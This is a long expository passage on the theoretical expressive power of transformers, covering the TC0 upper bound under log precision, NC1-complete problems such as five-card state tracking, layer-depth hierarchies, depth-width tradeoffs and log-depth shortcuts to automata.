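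Length matters for softmax attention because many low-scoring positions can together outweigh the highest-scoring one. Suppose the input is a single 1 among zeros, and a head scores the 1 five points higher than each zero. A saturated head puts all its weight on the 1 at every length. Softmax gives the 1 94% of the weight among 10 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and about 0.15% among 100,000.

If γ is the gap between the highest score and the next one down, the absolute differences between the softmax weights and the saturated weights add up to at most

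2n·e^(−γ),

according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). Keeping this bound below 0.01 takes a gap of about 12.2 for 1,000 tokens and 19.1 for a million. The gap therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the length. On a computer with limited precision, a large enough gap makes the smaller weights round to exactly zero, and the two kinds of attention become identical.

Hahn also proved that if a softmax transformer has bounded weights and position vectors, and the steps at each position are smooth enough, changing one earlier symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by the string length n. Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives a softmax transformer for parity that still answers correctly at every length, but without layer normalisation it becomes less confident as the string grows.

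Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that softmax attention can approximate any saturated transformer, with the same weights, if the attention scores are divided by a small enough number, called the temperature. The temperature must be somewhat smaller than the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower score. In many constructions, this gap shrinks as the input grows, so the temperature must also fall, but standard transformers use the same scaling at every length.

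Softmax heads can also give unequal weights to many positions, which saturated heads can't do. The 2021 circuit does not cover softmax heads because computing exponentials can require more bits than the circuit allows. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the TC0 bound for softmax transformers by assuming that every number has O(log n) bits.

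## What the ceiling rules out, and on what assumptions

Rounding makes ordinary softmax attention simple enough for threshold circuits to simulate. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assume that on an input of n tokens, each vector in the transformer has at most c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, and can be computed using at most that much memory. The circuit can then look up the exponential in a softmax weight instead of calculating it. The rounded exponential depends only on the vectors at two positions, which together have at most 2c·log₂ n bits, so a table with n^(2c) entries can hold every possible value. The same argument covers any other attention function.

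As with saturated attention, the circuit needs threshold gates to add up n numbers. An exact sum of floating-point numbers can be too long (2^100 + 1 takes 101 binary digits), so the transformer in the proof drops terms that are too small to matter, as real hardware does. Suppose a circuit for such a sum has depth D. Each layer then takes two sums, one for the total of the exponentials and one for the weighted average, and three lookup tables of depth 3. Another table embeds the tokens, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

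3 + (9 + 2D)·L.

For 96 layers this is 867 + 192D, regardless of input length. A program with O(log n) memory can write out the circuit, which puts the transformer in uniform TC0.

With O(log n) bits, a vector can point to any position in the input but can't store the whole input. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this assumption realistic because actual models use 16- or 32-bit numbers and read thousands of tokens. They suggest that the ceiling comes from parallelism. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, which makes training at massive scale practical, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits.

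They also proved a partial converse. A transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit.

### A logic with majority votes

In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal restate the ceiling as a logic called FO(M), first-order logic with majority. Its sentences describe the positions in a string. The formula a(i) is true if token i is an a, and formulas can also compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. The quantifier ∃i means "for some position i", ∀i means "for every position i", and Mi means "for at least half of all positions i". For strings of a's and b's, the sentence

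(Mi. a(i)) ∧ (Mj. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k, l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

is true when the string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The first two parts make the numbers equal, and the third forbids a b before an a. The string aaaabbbb passes, aaabbbbb fails the first part, and baaaabbb fails the third.

For every log-precision transformer that outputs yes or no, some FO(M) sentence is true of exactly the strings, of any length, for which the output is yes. David Mix Barrington, Neil Immerman and Howard Straubing had shown in 1990 that FO(M) defines exactly the problems in TC0 under the stricter, logarithmic-time form of uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore proved the result by building TC0 circuits that meet this condition and compute the transformer's output.

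Majority quantifiers can also express "exactly k positions", so parity can be written as "for some k, exactly k tokens are 1 and the last binary digit of k is 1". *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* notes that first-order logic without majority quantifiers still covers hard-attention transformers but not softmax ones.

The theorem does not show that every FO(M) sentence corresponds to a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many do not, and conjecture that two levels of nested quantifiers are enough to describe any transformer. They also point out that integer division is as hard as any problem in FO(M), so a simple translation can turn a transformer's computation on an input into one division, with the answer in a single binary digit of the quotient.

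### What more or less precision changes

With a constant number of bits per number, a head can't average over a long input. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with p bits, at most 2^(2^p) of a head's attention weights can be nonzero. On a long enough input, equal weights all round to zero, so the head that computes majority stops working. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers with constant precision and a fixed number of layers stay within AC0, even if the length of their vectors grows polynomially with the length of the input. According to *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025), hard attention can simulate softmax attention in transformers with fixed precision and fixed width.

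Real computers have constant precision, so AC0 is strictly speaking the correct ceiling for real models, but it matters only at extreme lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that 8-bit numbers allow equal attention over about 2,000 tokens, standard 16-bit numbers over about 67 million, and the 16-bit format bfloat16 over more than 10^40. Assuming constant precision can therefore give misleading predictions. For example, *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) implies that constant-precision transformers can't recognise a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones at every length. But in experiments, transformers have learned a harder version with three equal blocks.

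Chiang showed that softmax transformers are still in TC0, with logarithmic-time uniformity, even when their numbers have polynomially many bits. The difficult step is again the sum, because the n terms can differ enormously in size. Chiang's circuit groups terms of similar size into blocks and adds up each block exactly. The rounded result depends only on the block with the largest sum and, if there is a rounding tie, the sign of the second largest. The circuit computes exponentials by adding enough terms of their Taylor series.

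Chiang also dropped the rounding assumption for most softmax transformers. For any polynomial q, a TC0 circuit can approximate the exact output to within 2^(−q(n)). If the exact output is always further than that from the boundary between yes and no, the circuit gives the same answers as the transformer. A transformer of this kind could exceed the ceiling through precision only if its answers depended on even smaller differences.

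### Boolean formulas and five cards

A problem is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 has a very simple translation into it. If a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers solved one such problem for inputs of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

One NC1-complete problem is to evaluate a Boolean formula such as

(0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1).

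The first bracketed part is false and the second is true, so the formula is true. Chiang notes that transformers can check whether the brackets in a formula match, which is enough to check its syntax. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that working out the truth value of a Boolean formula is NC1-complete.

Another is to keep track of five cards. Suppose each bit of the input is an instruction. A 0 moves the last card to the front, and a 1 moves the fourth card to the front and leaves the fifth where it is. The input 0, 1, 0 has this effect:

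| Instruction | Order of the cards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 0 | E A B C D |
| 1 | C E A B D |
| 0 | D C E A B |

The word problem for S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, is to decide whether a sequence of permutations puts every object back in its original place. Suppose the objects are cards in the order ABCDE, and 0 and 1 stand for two of the permutations. The sequence 0, 1, 0 doesn't restore the original order, but five 0s in a row do. A transformer can't solve the problem by counting the 0s and 1s, because 0 then 1 gives CEABD, while 1 then 0 gives EDABC. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) uses these two permutations and shows that even deciding whether card A is back at the front is NC1-complete.

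Barrington's theorem explains why shuffling is so hard. Let p move the cards in places 1, 2 and 3 one place round, so that the third goes to the front, and let q do the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Carrying out p, then q, then undoing p, then undoing q turns ABCDE into AEBDC. If we leave out p and its reversal, q is followed directly by its reversal, and the cards end up where they started. The same happens if we leave out q and its reversal. So if a bit x controls whether we carry out p and its reversal, and a bit y does the same for q, the order changes exactly when x AND y is true.

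The result is again a rotation of three cards, so p and q can be replaced by longer sequences that compute other formulas. A fixed permutation at the end of a sequence acts as a NOT. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) gives Barrington's original version, which rotates all five cards and turns a circuit of depth d into at most 4^d permutations. An NC1 circuit has depth d = c·log₂ n, so it becomes at most n^(2c) permutations, which is polynomial in n. A shallow solution to the word problem would therefore give a shallow solution to every problem in NC1.

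The construction fails with four cards because after three levels of nesting the moves always cancel out. Groups in which this eventually happens are called solvable, and their word problems are in TC0. Chiang notes that saturated transformers with suitable position encodings can recognise the corresponding strings. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) states Barrington's theorem for every finite group that is not solvable. The smallest such group is A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

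*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses card shuffling as a model for state tracking in general. Other state-tracking tasks in NC1, such as following a fixed set of objects as people exchange them, can be translated into shuffling problems. The five-card problem therefore tests whether a model can update a state many times in one pass.

### Problems outside the ceiling on weaker assumptions

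Further exclusions involve three larger classes of problems. L contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory, P those it can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. L contains NC1, P contains L, and NP contains P. The table lists problems that a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve across all input lengths, and the assumption behind each exclusion.

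| Problem | Assumption |
|---|---|
| evaluating Boolean formulas; composing permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| deciding whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L |
| Horn-clause satisfiability; deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
| satisfiability of arbitrary Boolean formulas | TC0 ≠ NP |
| computing the permanent of a matrix | none |

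The assumptions become weaker further down the table. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from L, P and NP, but the reverse need not hold. We can therefore be more confident that the Horn-clause problem is ruled out than that the five-card problem is.

Horn-clause satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of facts, prohibitions and rules such as "if A and B, then C" can all hold at once. The obvious method takes many steps in sequence, because each conclusion can trigger further rules. The problem is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P reduces to it. The grammar problem is P-complete only when the grammar is part of the input and may contain rules that produce the empty string. Merrill and Sabharwal also list systems of linear equations, but these are P-complete only if the solution is required to have no negative numbers.

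The permanent of a matrix is a sum over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and each column, with the chosen entries multiplied together. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Eric Allender proved that no TC0 circuits with logarithmic-time uniformity can compute it. Merrill and Sabharwal's first proof guaranteed only the weaker, logarithmic-memory form of uniformity, so they still needed an assumption to exclude the permanent, which the logic paper later removed.

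### Limits at every length and limits of one model

Each exclusion means that no single transformer gives the right answer on all inputs of all lengths, but it doesn't establish a length at which a particular model must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve these problems easily when n is small, and a model with a maximum input length could in principle be correct on every input it accepts. A model could also be right on most long inputs, since the theorem concerns exact solutions. The theorem covers only a single pass, not a model that generates intermediate tokens and uses them as input.

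For the same reason, failure on short inputs isn't evidence of the ceiling. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) trained four-layer transformers on trees in which every node takes the majority value of its three children. This problem is in NC1, and nobody has proved that it lies outside TC0. On trees with 27 leaves, the transformers predicted the root's value with 79.7% accuracy. A small network that received only the fraction of leaves equal to 1 reached 80.0%, so the transformers had probably learned little beyond counting. When training also rewarded correct values for the smaller subtrees, accuracy became nearly perfect on trees with 27 and 81 leaves, which shows that the earlier failure came from the training signal rather than from a limit on what the layers could compute.

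Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories, including the TC0 ceiling, with the behaviour of trained transformers. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. For an upper bound such as TC0, "easy" means only that the theory does not exclude the task. A model's errors on the five-card problem would not by themselves show that it had reached the ceiling, because the obstacle may lie in training, as with parity.

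Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test the complexity assumptions. If a transformer trained on an NC1-complete problem generalised perfectly to harder instances, this would be evidence that the problem is in TC0 after all, but only weak evidence, because no experiment can cover every input length.

### The assumptions in December 2026

The first four assumptions in the table were still unproved in early December 2026. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 10 November 2026) describes the relationship between TC0 and NC1 as open. Mathematicians have proved separations only between classes that are much further apart. For example, uniform TC0 is smaller than the counting hierarchy, which contains NP, and NC1 is smaller than the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

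Later in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the best-known conjecture about algebraic circuits. These circuits build polynomials from variables and constants using only addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of moderate-degree polynomials that polynomial-size circuits can compute, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Anthropic's computer-checked proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in n.

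As Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the result doesn't separate any Boolean classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply numbers, while a Boolean circuit can work with their individual digits. The Boolean counterpart of the theorem would be that polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) can't count the solutions to NP problems. That is unproved, and proving it would not separate TC0 from NC1, since it concerns a much larger class.

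OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 does not help either. Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes it as a lower bound for arithmetic circuits, and a bound of about n^2.25 operations is still polynomial. Gasarch had never considered that anyone might prove such a lower bound, which is a reason for caution about how long the Boolean questions will stay open. However, Fortnow wrote on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP. A proof that P ≠ NP would settle the satisfiability row of the table, but not the three rows above it.

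Another assumption about computational hardness turned out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis held that satisfiability for formulas with three variables per clause takes time at least 2^(cn) for some positive c, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis no longer establish their conclusions, though *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, notes that those conclusions may still be true. None of the exclusions in the table relied on the hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time.

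The assumption that TC0 differs from NC1 could similarly fail if someone found constant-depth threshold circuits for the five-card problem. The log-precision theorem would still hold, but it would no longer rule out formula evaluation and state tracking. Fixed-depth transformers might still be unable to solve these problems, since transformers may not be able to solve everything in TC0.

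## What each further transformer layer adds

The TC0 upper bound is the same for transformers with two layers and two hundred, so it can't show whether L + 1 layers do more than L. Showing that requires a task that L + 1 layers can solve and L layers can't. Tasks need more layers when the content of one position determines which position the model must read next. Distance alone doesn't add to the number of layers needed, because an attention head can read a distant position as easily as a nearby one.

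### Following pointers

Suppose each position in the input stores a pointer, meaning the number of another position. To read from position p, a head can give every position j the score

2pj − j² = p² − (p − j)².

This score is highest at j = p and at least 1 lower everywhere else. If the head multiplies all scores by a large enough factor, on the order of log n, the softmax puts so much weight on p that the head copies p's pointer correctly after rounding.

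In one layer, every position can follow its pointer and replace it with the pointer it finds there, so each pointer then covers two steps. Repeating this in the next layer gives pointers that cover four steps, and after L layers they cover 2^L steps. The table shows this for a chain of eight steps that leads from position 20 to position 1, which points to itself.

| Position | 20 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
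|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointer at the start | 17 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| after layer 1 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after layer 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| after layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In layer 1, position 20 reads from position 17 and finds 15. In layer 2 it reads from position 15, which now holds 9, and in layer 3 from position 9, which now holds 1. Three reads are enough for eight steps because all positions update their pointers at the same time, and each layer doubles the number of steps a pointer covers. The pointers in this example all lead to earlier positions, so the method works in a decoder, where each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. It also works in an encoder, where each position can read the whole input.

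### The k-hop task

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a version of this problem in which the model must work out the pointers itself. For one hop, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. In the string baebcabebdea, the final token is a, and the previous a was followed by b. A second hop starts from that b. The b before it was followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

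The transformer has one head per layer and vectors of constant length. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. In the second, each position attends to the latest position whose preceding token matches its own token, which gives a pointer for one hop. Every later layer doubles the number of hops the pointer covers. To handle values of k that aren't powers of two, each position also stores a second pointer, which combines the jumps that correspond to 1s in the binary form of k.

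Sanford and colleagues state that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Their proof establishes this only when k is a power of two. For other values, their construction needs one more layer. With k = 3, for instance, the formula gives three layers, but the construction covers only two hops in three layers. Rounding up corrects the count, so the construction uses five layers for eight hops and six for nine.

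The corrected formula also fits their experiments. They trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 tokens from an alphabet of four. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The attention patterns of the trained models closely matched the pointers in the construction.

Their lower bound on the number of layers depends on a conjecture about massively parallel computation, a model in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, each machine can compute any function of its own memory and then exchange messages no larger than that memory. The conjecture, called the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, is that such machines need at least on the order of log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes.

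Sanford and colleagues show that the machines can simulate L transformer layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. They turn a graph with k edges into a k-hop problem by writing out the list of edges k/2 times, encoded so that every two hops cross one edge. After k hops, the walk has crossed k/2 edges, which brings it back to its starting point if the graph consists of two cycles and to the opposite side if there is only one. So if the conjecture is true, a transformer needs at least on the order of log k layers for k hops, unless the number of heads times the vector length grows about as fast as k.

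This bound covers both encoders and decoders, and it holds even if each position can apply any function to its own vector. But it requires k to grow as a power of the input length, and it ignores constant factors. It therefore implies that no fixed number of layers is enough as k grows, but not that five layers can do something that four can't.

Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a recurrent network, which processes one token after another, must have at least k layers or a width on the order of N/k⁶ to solve the k-hop task on N tokens. It cannot use pointer doubling, which requires all positions to look up their pointers at once.

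### An unconditional bound for decoders

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single attention layer of limited size can't compose two functions, and suggested that deeper transformers have a similar weakness. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit of this kind for any fixed number of layers without relying on an unproved assumption.

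Their task is to apply L functions one after another. The prompt lists the functions as tables in reverse order, from f_L down to f₁, followed by a starting value i₀ and a query (w₁, …, w_{L−1}). The model has to compute

i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1}).

A decoder with L + 1 layers can do this by reading the starting value in the first layer and looking up one function in each of the others. The number of heads can stay constant, and the length of the vectors only has to grow as a power of log n. With L layers, the task is impossible for large n if

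H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where H is the number of heads, d the length of each head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. Removing one layer therefore means that the size of the model has to grow as a power of n instead of a power of log n.

In a decoder, the query prevents pointer doubling because the right entry of f₂ depends on w₁ as well as on the value of f₁. Since w₁ comes at the end of the prompt, positions in the tables can't attend to it. Without this dependence on w₁, each entry in the table of f₁ could look up its value in the table of f₂, which comes earlier in the prompt, and store the result of applying both functions. In an encoder, the table positions can attend to w₁, so doubling works and on the order of log L layers are enough.

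The proof of the lower bound treats the computation as a game between players who each hold one part of the prompt. Each layer is a round of messages from earlier parts to later ones. A head at one position receives only a weighted sum of d-dimensional vectors and the total of the weights from each table, so a player with t positions receives at most 2Hdp·t bits from each earlier player per round. Chen and colleagues make the tables much longer towards the start of the prompt, so these messages can convey only a small part of an earlier table.

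The proof then uses induction to show that, after each round, many versions of the earlier tables would still have produced exactly the same messages, while the later parts of the prompt can still lead to many different intermediate values. After L rounds, the final position can't distinguish between many possible tables for f_L. There are too many of these tables for them all to agree on every entry that might be queried, so two of them must differ on such an entry. The transformer gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

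The theorem applies to every decoder that answers in a single pass. It lets each position apply any function to its own vector, so the bound also covers layer normalisation, position encodings and mixture-of-experts layers. The theorem doesn't cover encoders, and Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for them would imply a breakthrough in lower bounds for threshold circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the usual method of fixing some inputs, which Hahn used for hard attention, doesn't work on symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1.

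With two layers, the theorem requires the size Hdp to exceed n^(1/256), which is only about 1.06 for a million tokens. The theorem proves that an additional layer makes a difference for sufficiently long inputs, but it puts no real limit on a model with any realistic context length.

### A strict hierarchy for counting

In Chen and colleagues' result, the deeper transformer still has to grow, though slowly, with the length of the input. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) compare transformers whose weights stay the same at every input length. They prove that, within a restricted class of these transformers, every additional layer makes new problems solvable.

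Their transformers are decoders without position encodings. They round every number to a fixed number of bits, except inside attention, where they compute the two sums in a weighted average exactly and round only the quotient. A head can therefore still average over an input of any length.

These transformers solve exactly the problems that a certain counting logic can express. Its formulas count how many positions up to the current one have some property, then compare the counts. For brackets to match, for example, there must be as many opening brackets as closing ones, and no position may have more closing than opening brackets up to that point. The second condition counts positions that are themselves defined by counts, so it has depth two. In general, k layers correspond to k levels of nested counting. The logic is equivalent to a simple programming language called C-RASP. According to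 *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a transformer of width 2q plus a constant can run a C-RASP program with q variables.

The problems that separate the levels are simple. Let B_k be the set of strings of exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so that aabbba is in B₃. Yang and colleagues prove that k layers can recognise B_k but k − 1 layers can't. One way to recognise it is to find an a, then a b with such an a before it, then an a with such a b before it, and so on, with one level of counting for each block.

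The proof that fewer levels are not enough removes levels one at a time. A string of a's and b's traces a path through a grid, with the number of a's so far on one axis and the number of b's on the other. Each innermost comparison of counts, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of these lines cross. The proof fixes the beginning and end of the string so that the free part of the path stays inside this rectangle. The results of the innermost comparisons never change there, so constants can replace the comparisons and the formula loses a level.

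When only one level is left, the formula can count the letters in the free part of the string but can't detect their order. The fixed beginning is chosen so that the string has the right number of blocks if the b's come first in the free part, and two too many if the a's come first. The formula accepts both strings or neither, so it doesn't recognise the set.

A similar hierarchy, with different separating problems, holds for several common position encodings, including RoPE. These results are all for the rounded model, which differs slightly from an ordinary softmax transformer.

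To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with one to ten layers to predict which symbols could come next at each point in a string from B_k. This is easier than recognising B_k, because the model is never given a string that starts wrongly or has too many blocks. For B₃, the model only has to detect when an a comes after at least one b, which takes a single level of counting. In general, the theory predicts that k − 2 layers are enough and k − 3 are not.

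The models were trained on strings of 201 to 250 symbols, and an answer counted as correct only if every prediction in the string was right.

| Blocks | Layers the theory requires | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the required layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The prediction is accurate for up to about eleven blocks, and many of the models were still fully accurate on strings up to twice as long as those in training. At twelve blocks, even a ten-layer model scored only 62%. Ten layers are enough in theory, so the low score is probably due to training. The 75% and 77% scores are also compatible with the theory, which rules out only perfect performance at every length.

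### How width limits the benefit of depth

These results don't show how to divide a fixed number of weights between more layers and wider ones. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) found that depth is much more valuable than width until the number of layers reaches a threshold that depends on the width. Beyond that threshold, the advantage disappears.

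Their theory uses separation rank to measure how strongly a network can make the two halves of its input interact. A function's separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write it as a sum of products, each a function of the first half times a function of the second. For example, if each half is a single number, (x + y)² has rank 3, since it equals x²·1 + 2x·y + 1·y².

The theorems cover a simplified transformer without softmax, layer normalisation or ReLU. Each layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, so its output contains products of three numbers from the layer before. After L layers, the output contains products of 3^L numbers. If L is below log₃ w, where w is the width, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly in proportion to 3^L but only logarithmically with w. A much shallower network would need an enormous width to compute the same function. If L is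 above log₃ w, this logarithm lies between about ½·w·L and 2·w·L, so depth and width contribute in the same way.

These bounds hold for almost all weights, whereas the exponential counts of linear regions require specially chosen ones. But the bounds concern exact computation, and a function with a very high separation rank may be close to one with a low rank. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of about four above the threshold, which is too large a gap to tell whether a fixed number of weights is better used for depth or width.

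Levine and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformer language models with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million weights. Among models of equal size, the deeper ones had lower error only if they were wide enough. Small models did better with fewer, wider layers, which the theory had not predicted. From their fitted curve, a network with L layers begins to lose to a deeper one of the same size when its width exceeds about

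154 × 1.057^L.

The exponential form agrees with the theory, but the rate differs greatly. In the theorem, the width has to triple for each additional layer to remain useful, while in the experiments it has to grow by less than 6%. For a width of 768, the theoretical threshold is about 6 layers and the measured one about 29. The simplified model therefore explains why the best depth grows slowly with width, but doesn't predict that depth. The curve also reflects how well these models trained, not only what they could represent. Levine and colleagues extrapolated it to estimate that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would have done better with 80 layers than with its 96.

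### One layer for each level of a grammar

One reason to want more layers is that language is nested, with words forming phrases and phrases forming larger phrases. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers whose depth grows in proportion to the number of levels of nesting.

One construction handles grammars in which every sentence has a tree with exactly d levels of rules, and no phrase can contain another of the same kind. The transformer has d ordinary blocks, each with an attention step and a feedforward step. In the first block, attention gathers the words that belong to the same small phrase, and the feedforward step looks up which rule produced them and stores the name of the phrase. The second block combines these phrases into larger ones, and each later block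 does the same one level higher in the tree. Another 5d + 7 feedforward layers then work back down the tree to find which words can come next.

If every rule combines exactly two parts, a ten-level grammar produces 1,024-word sentences, and the construction uses 10 blocks and 57 feedforward layers. An earlier construction for parsing with transformers needed a number of layers proportional to sentence length.

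The width of each block grows with the number of possible tree shapes, because the block needs a separate attention head for each one. There is only one shape if all rules combine two parts. If each phrase can have either two or three parts, there are 1,872 shapes with three levels and about 6.6 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result gives no tight bounds for real collections of text.

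Their attention is also simplified. It has no softmax and its weights depend only on position, although the paper outlines how standard attention with larger heads could imitate it. The theorem shows that the stated number of layers is enough for this kind of transformer, but not that any transformer needs that many. The theorem also excludes recursive grammars, in which a clause can contain another clause without limit. Their trees have no maximum depth, so a transformer that uses one block per level would need more layers for more deeply nested sentences.

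## Depth that grows with the length of the input

The TC0 limit applies only to transformers with a fixed number of layers. If the number of layers grows with the input length n, even as slowly as log n, a transformer can follow five cards through any number of shuffles. It can do this with fewer layers than shuffles because it can work on different parts of the sequence at the same time.

### Combining updates in pairs

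Composition is associative. If updates a, b and c are applied in that order, combining a with b first gives the same result as combining b with c first. So we can split a long sequence into blocks, work out the effect of each block separately, and then combine the effects of neighbouring blocks.

In the card problem, a 0 moves the last card to the front and a 1 moves the fourth card to the front. The table traces the eight instructions 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Each entry is the order you get by applying one block of instructions to ABCDE.

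| Round | Effect of each block |
|---|---|
| start | EABCD, DABCE, EABCD, EABCD, DABCE, DABCE, DABCE, EABCD |
| after round 1 | CEABD, DEABC, CDABE, EDABC |
| after round 2 | BDCEA, EBCDA |
| after round 3 | ADCEB |

In the last round, the block EBCDA swaps the first and last cards. Doing this to BDCEA gives ADCEB, the same order we get by carrying out the eight instructions one at a time.

The seven combinations take only three rounds because those in the same round happen at once. A million updates take 20 rounds. A block's effect is always one of 120 permutations, however many updates it contains, so a single table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination.

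A variant called the associative scan gives the order after every update instead of only after the last, and the number of rounds still grows as log n. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) describes how state-space models, a type of recurrent network, use this scan to process a whole sequence in parallel.

### Shortcuts to automata

Card tracking is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how many layers a transformer needs to reproduce an automaton's states over T symbols. It calls a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than T.

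"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut, meaning a transformer that simulates it on T input symbols with on the order of log T layers. Each symbol acts as a function from states to states, and such functions can be composed even when they are not reversible. In each layer, an attention head fetches the function for the neighbouring block of symbols, and the feedforward network composes it with the current block's function, which doubles the number of symbols covered. For an automaton with Q states, the construction needs vectors with on the order of Q entries.

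Solvable automata, which include parity but not the five-card problem, need only a constant number of layers. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks these automata down into a chain of counters that wrap around and memory cells that hold the last value written. One layer can simulate either kind of part. For a memory cell, an attention head attends to the latest write. For a counter, the layer works like the zigzag network for parity, so its feedforward block has to get wider as T grows. The length of the chain depends on Q but not on T.

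Some automata need even fewer layers than this theorem guarantees. For example, two layers are enough to simulate a walker in a corridor of any length with a wall at each end, if the feedforward block can take maxima.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The models read 100 random symbols and had to give the automaton's state after each one. For every automaton, including the one for five cards, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. Training was unstable, and the more complex automata needed deeper networks.

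These models also learned parity, which Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed to learn even on eight bits. Choosing the best of 20 runs may explain part of the difference. The detailed training signal may also have helped, since transformers sometimes failed on five cards when Liu and colleagues hid many of the intermediate states.

Accuracy on parity and nested brackets dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that training covered every position in the test, helped only partly. Accuracy on parity also fell at the training length when the share of ones moved away from one half. A model that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd would fail in this way, because those counts were rare in training. A recurrent network had perfect accuracy in all these tests.

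### Repeating one block of layers

The log-depth construction of Liu and colleagues uses different weights for each input length, so it doesn't show that one transformer can handle every length. It also leaves out the skip connections of real transformers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions.

Their model is a looped transformer, also called a universal transformer. It has s initial layers, a block of r layers and t final layers. On an input of n tokens, it runs the block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, so the total number of layers is

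s + r·⌈log₂ n⌉ + t.

The weights are the same at every input length and in every repetition. The proofs assume saturated attention, numbers with O(log n) bits, and layers that can each normalise selected entries of a vector.

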